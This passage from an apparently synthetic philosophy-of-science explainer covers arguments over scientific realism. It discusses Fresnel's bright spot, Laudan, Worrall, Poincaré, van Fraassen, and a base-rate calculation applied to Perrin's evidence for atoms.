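Some point out that false theories can be successful. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel submitted a wave theory of light for a prize of the French Academy of Sciences. Siméon Poisson, one of the judges, noticed that it implied an absurd result, a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a small disc. François Arago tried the experiment and found the spot. But Fresnel believed that light was a wave in a material called the ether, and physicists later stopped believing in the ether. Laudan collected many cases like this in 1981 and concluded that success is a poor sign of truth. Realists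 such as John Worrall answer that physicists kept Fresnel's equations, so the part of his theory that produced the success was roughly right. This seems a good answer for Fresnel, though it is much easier to say which part of a theory produced its success once one knows which part survived.

Another theory might have been equally successful. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré imagined someone measuring a huge triangle with rays of light and finding that its angles added up to 180 degrees. This result would be expected if space obeys the geometry taught in schools and light travels in straight lines, but also if space is curved and some force bends the light by just the right amount. Poincaré concluded that we choose the simpler description for convenience. A realist has to hold that simplicity is some evidence of truth, which is a substantial assumption, though many scientists share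 it.

Bas van Fraassen objected in 1980 that the success of science needs no explanation in terms of truth, because scientists discard theories that fail. The success of the theories they keep should surprise us no more than the ability of living animals to avoid predators. This explains why textbooks are full of successful theories, but not why a particular theory goes on to predict things that nobody had considered when scientists adopted it, such as Fresnel's bright spot.

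The realist also has to consider how likely a theory was before it succeeded. Suppose that only 1 in 1,000 of the theories under consideration is true, and that true theories always pass a certain test while false ones pass it 1% of the time. A theory that passes then has only a 9% chance of being true, because there are so many false theories. If it passes a second test that is independent and equally hard, the chance rises to 91%. The agreement Perrin found between many separate methods was therefore much stronger evidence than any single result. Chemists had also been relying on atoms for decades by then, in part to explain how many isomers they found, so few people could have thought that the chance of atoms existing was as low as 1 in 1,000 before Perrin's work.
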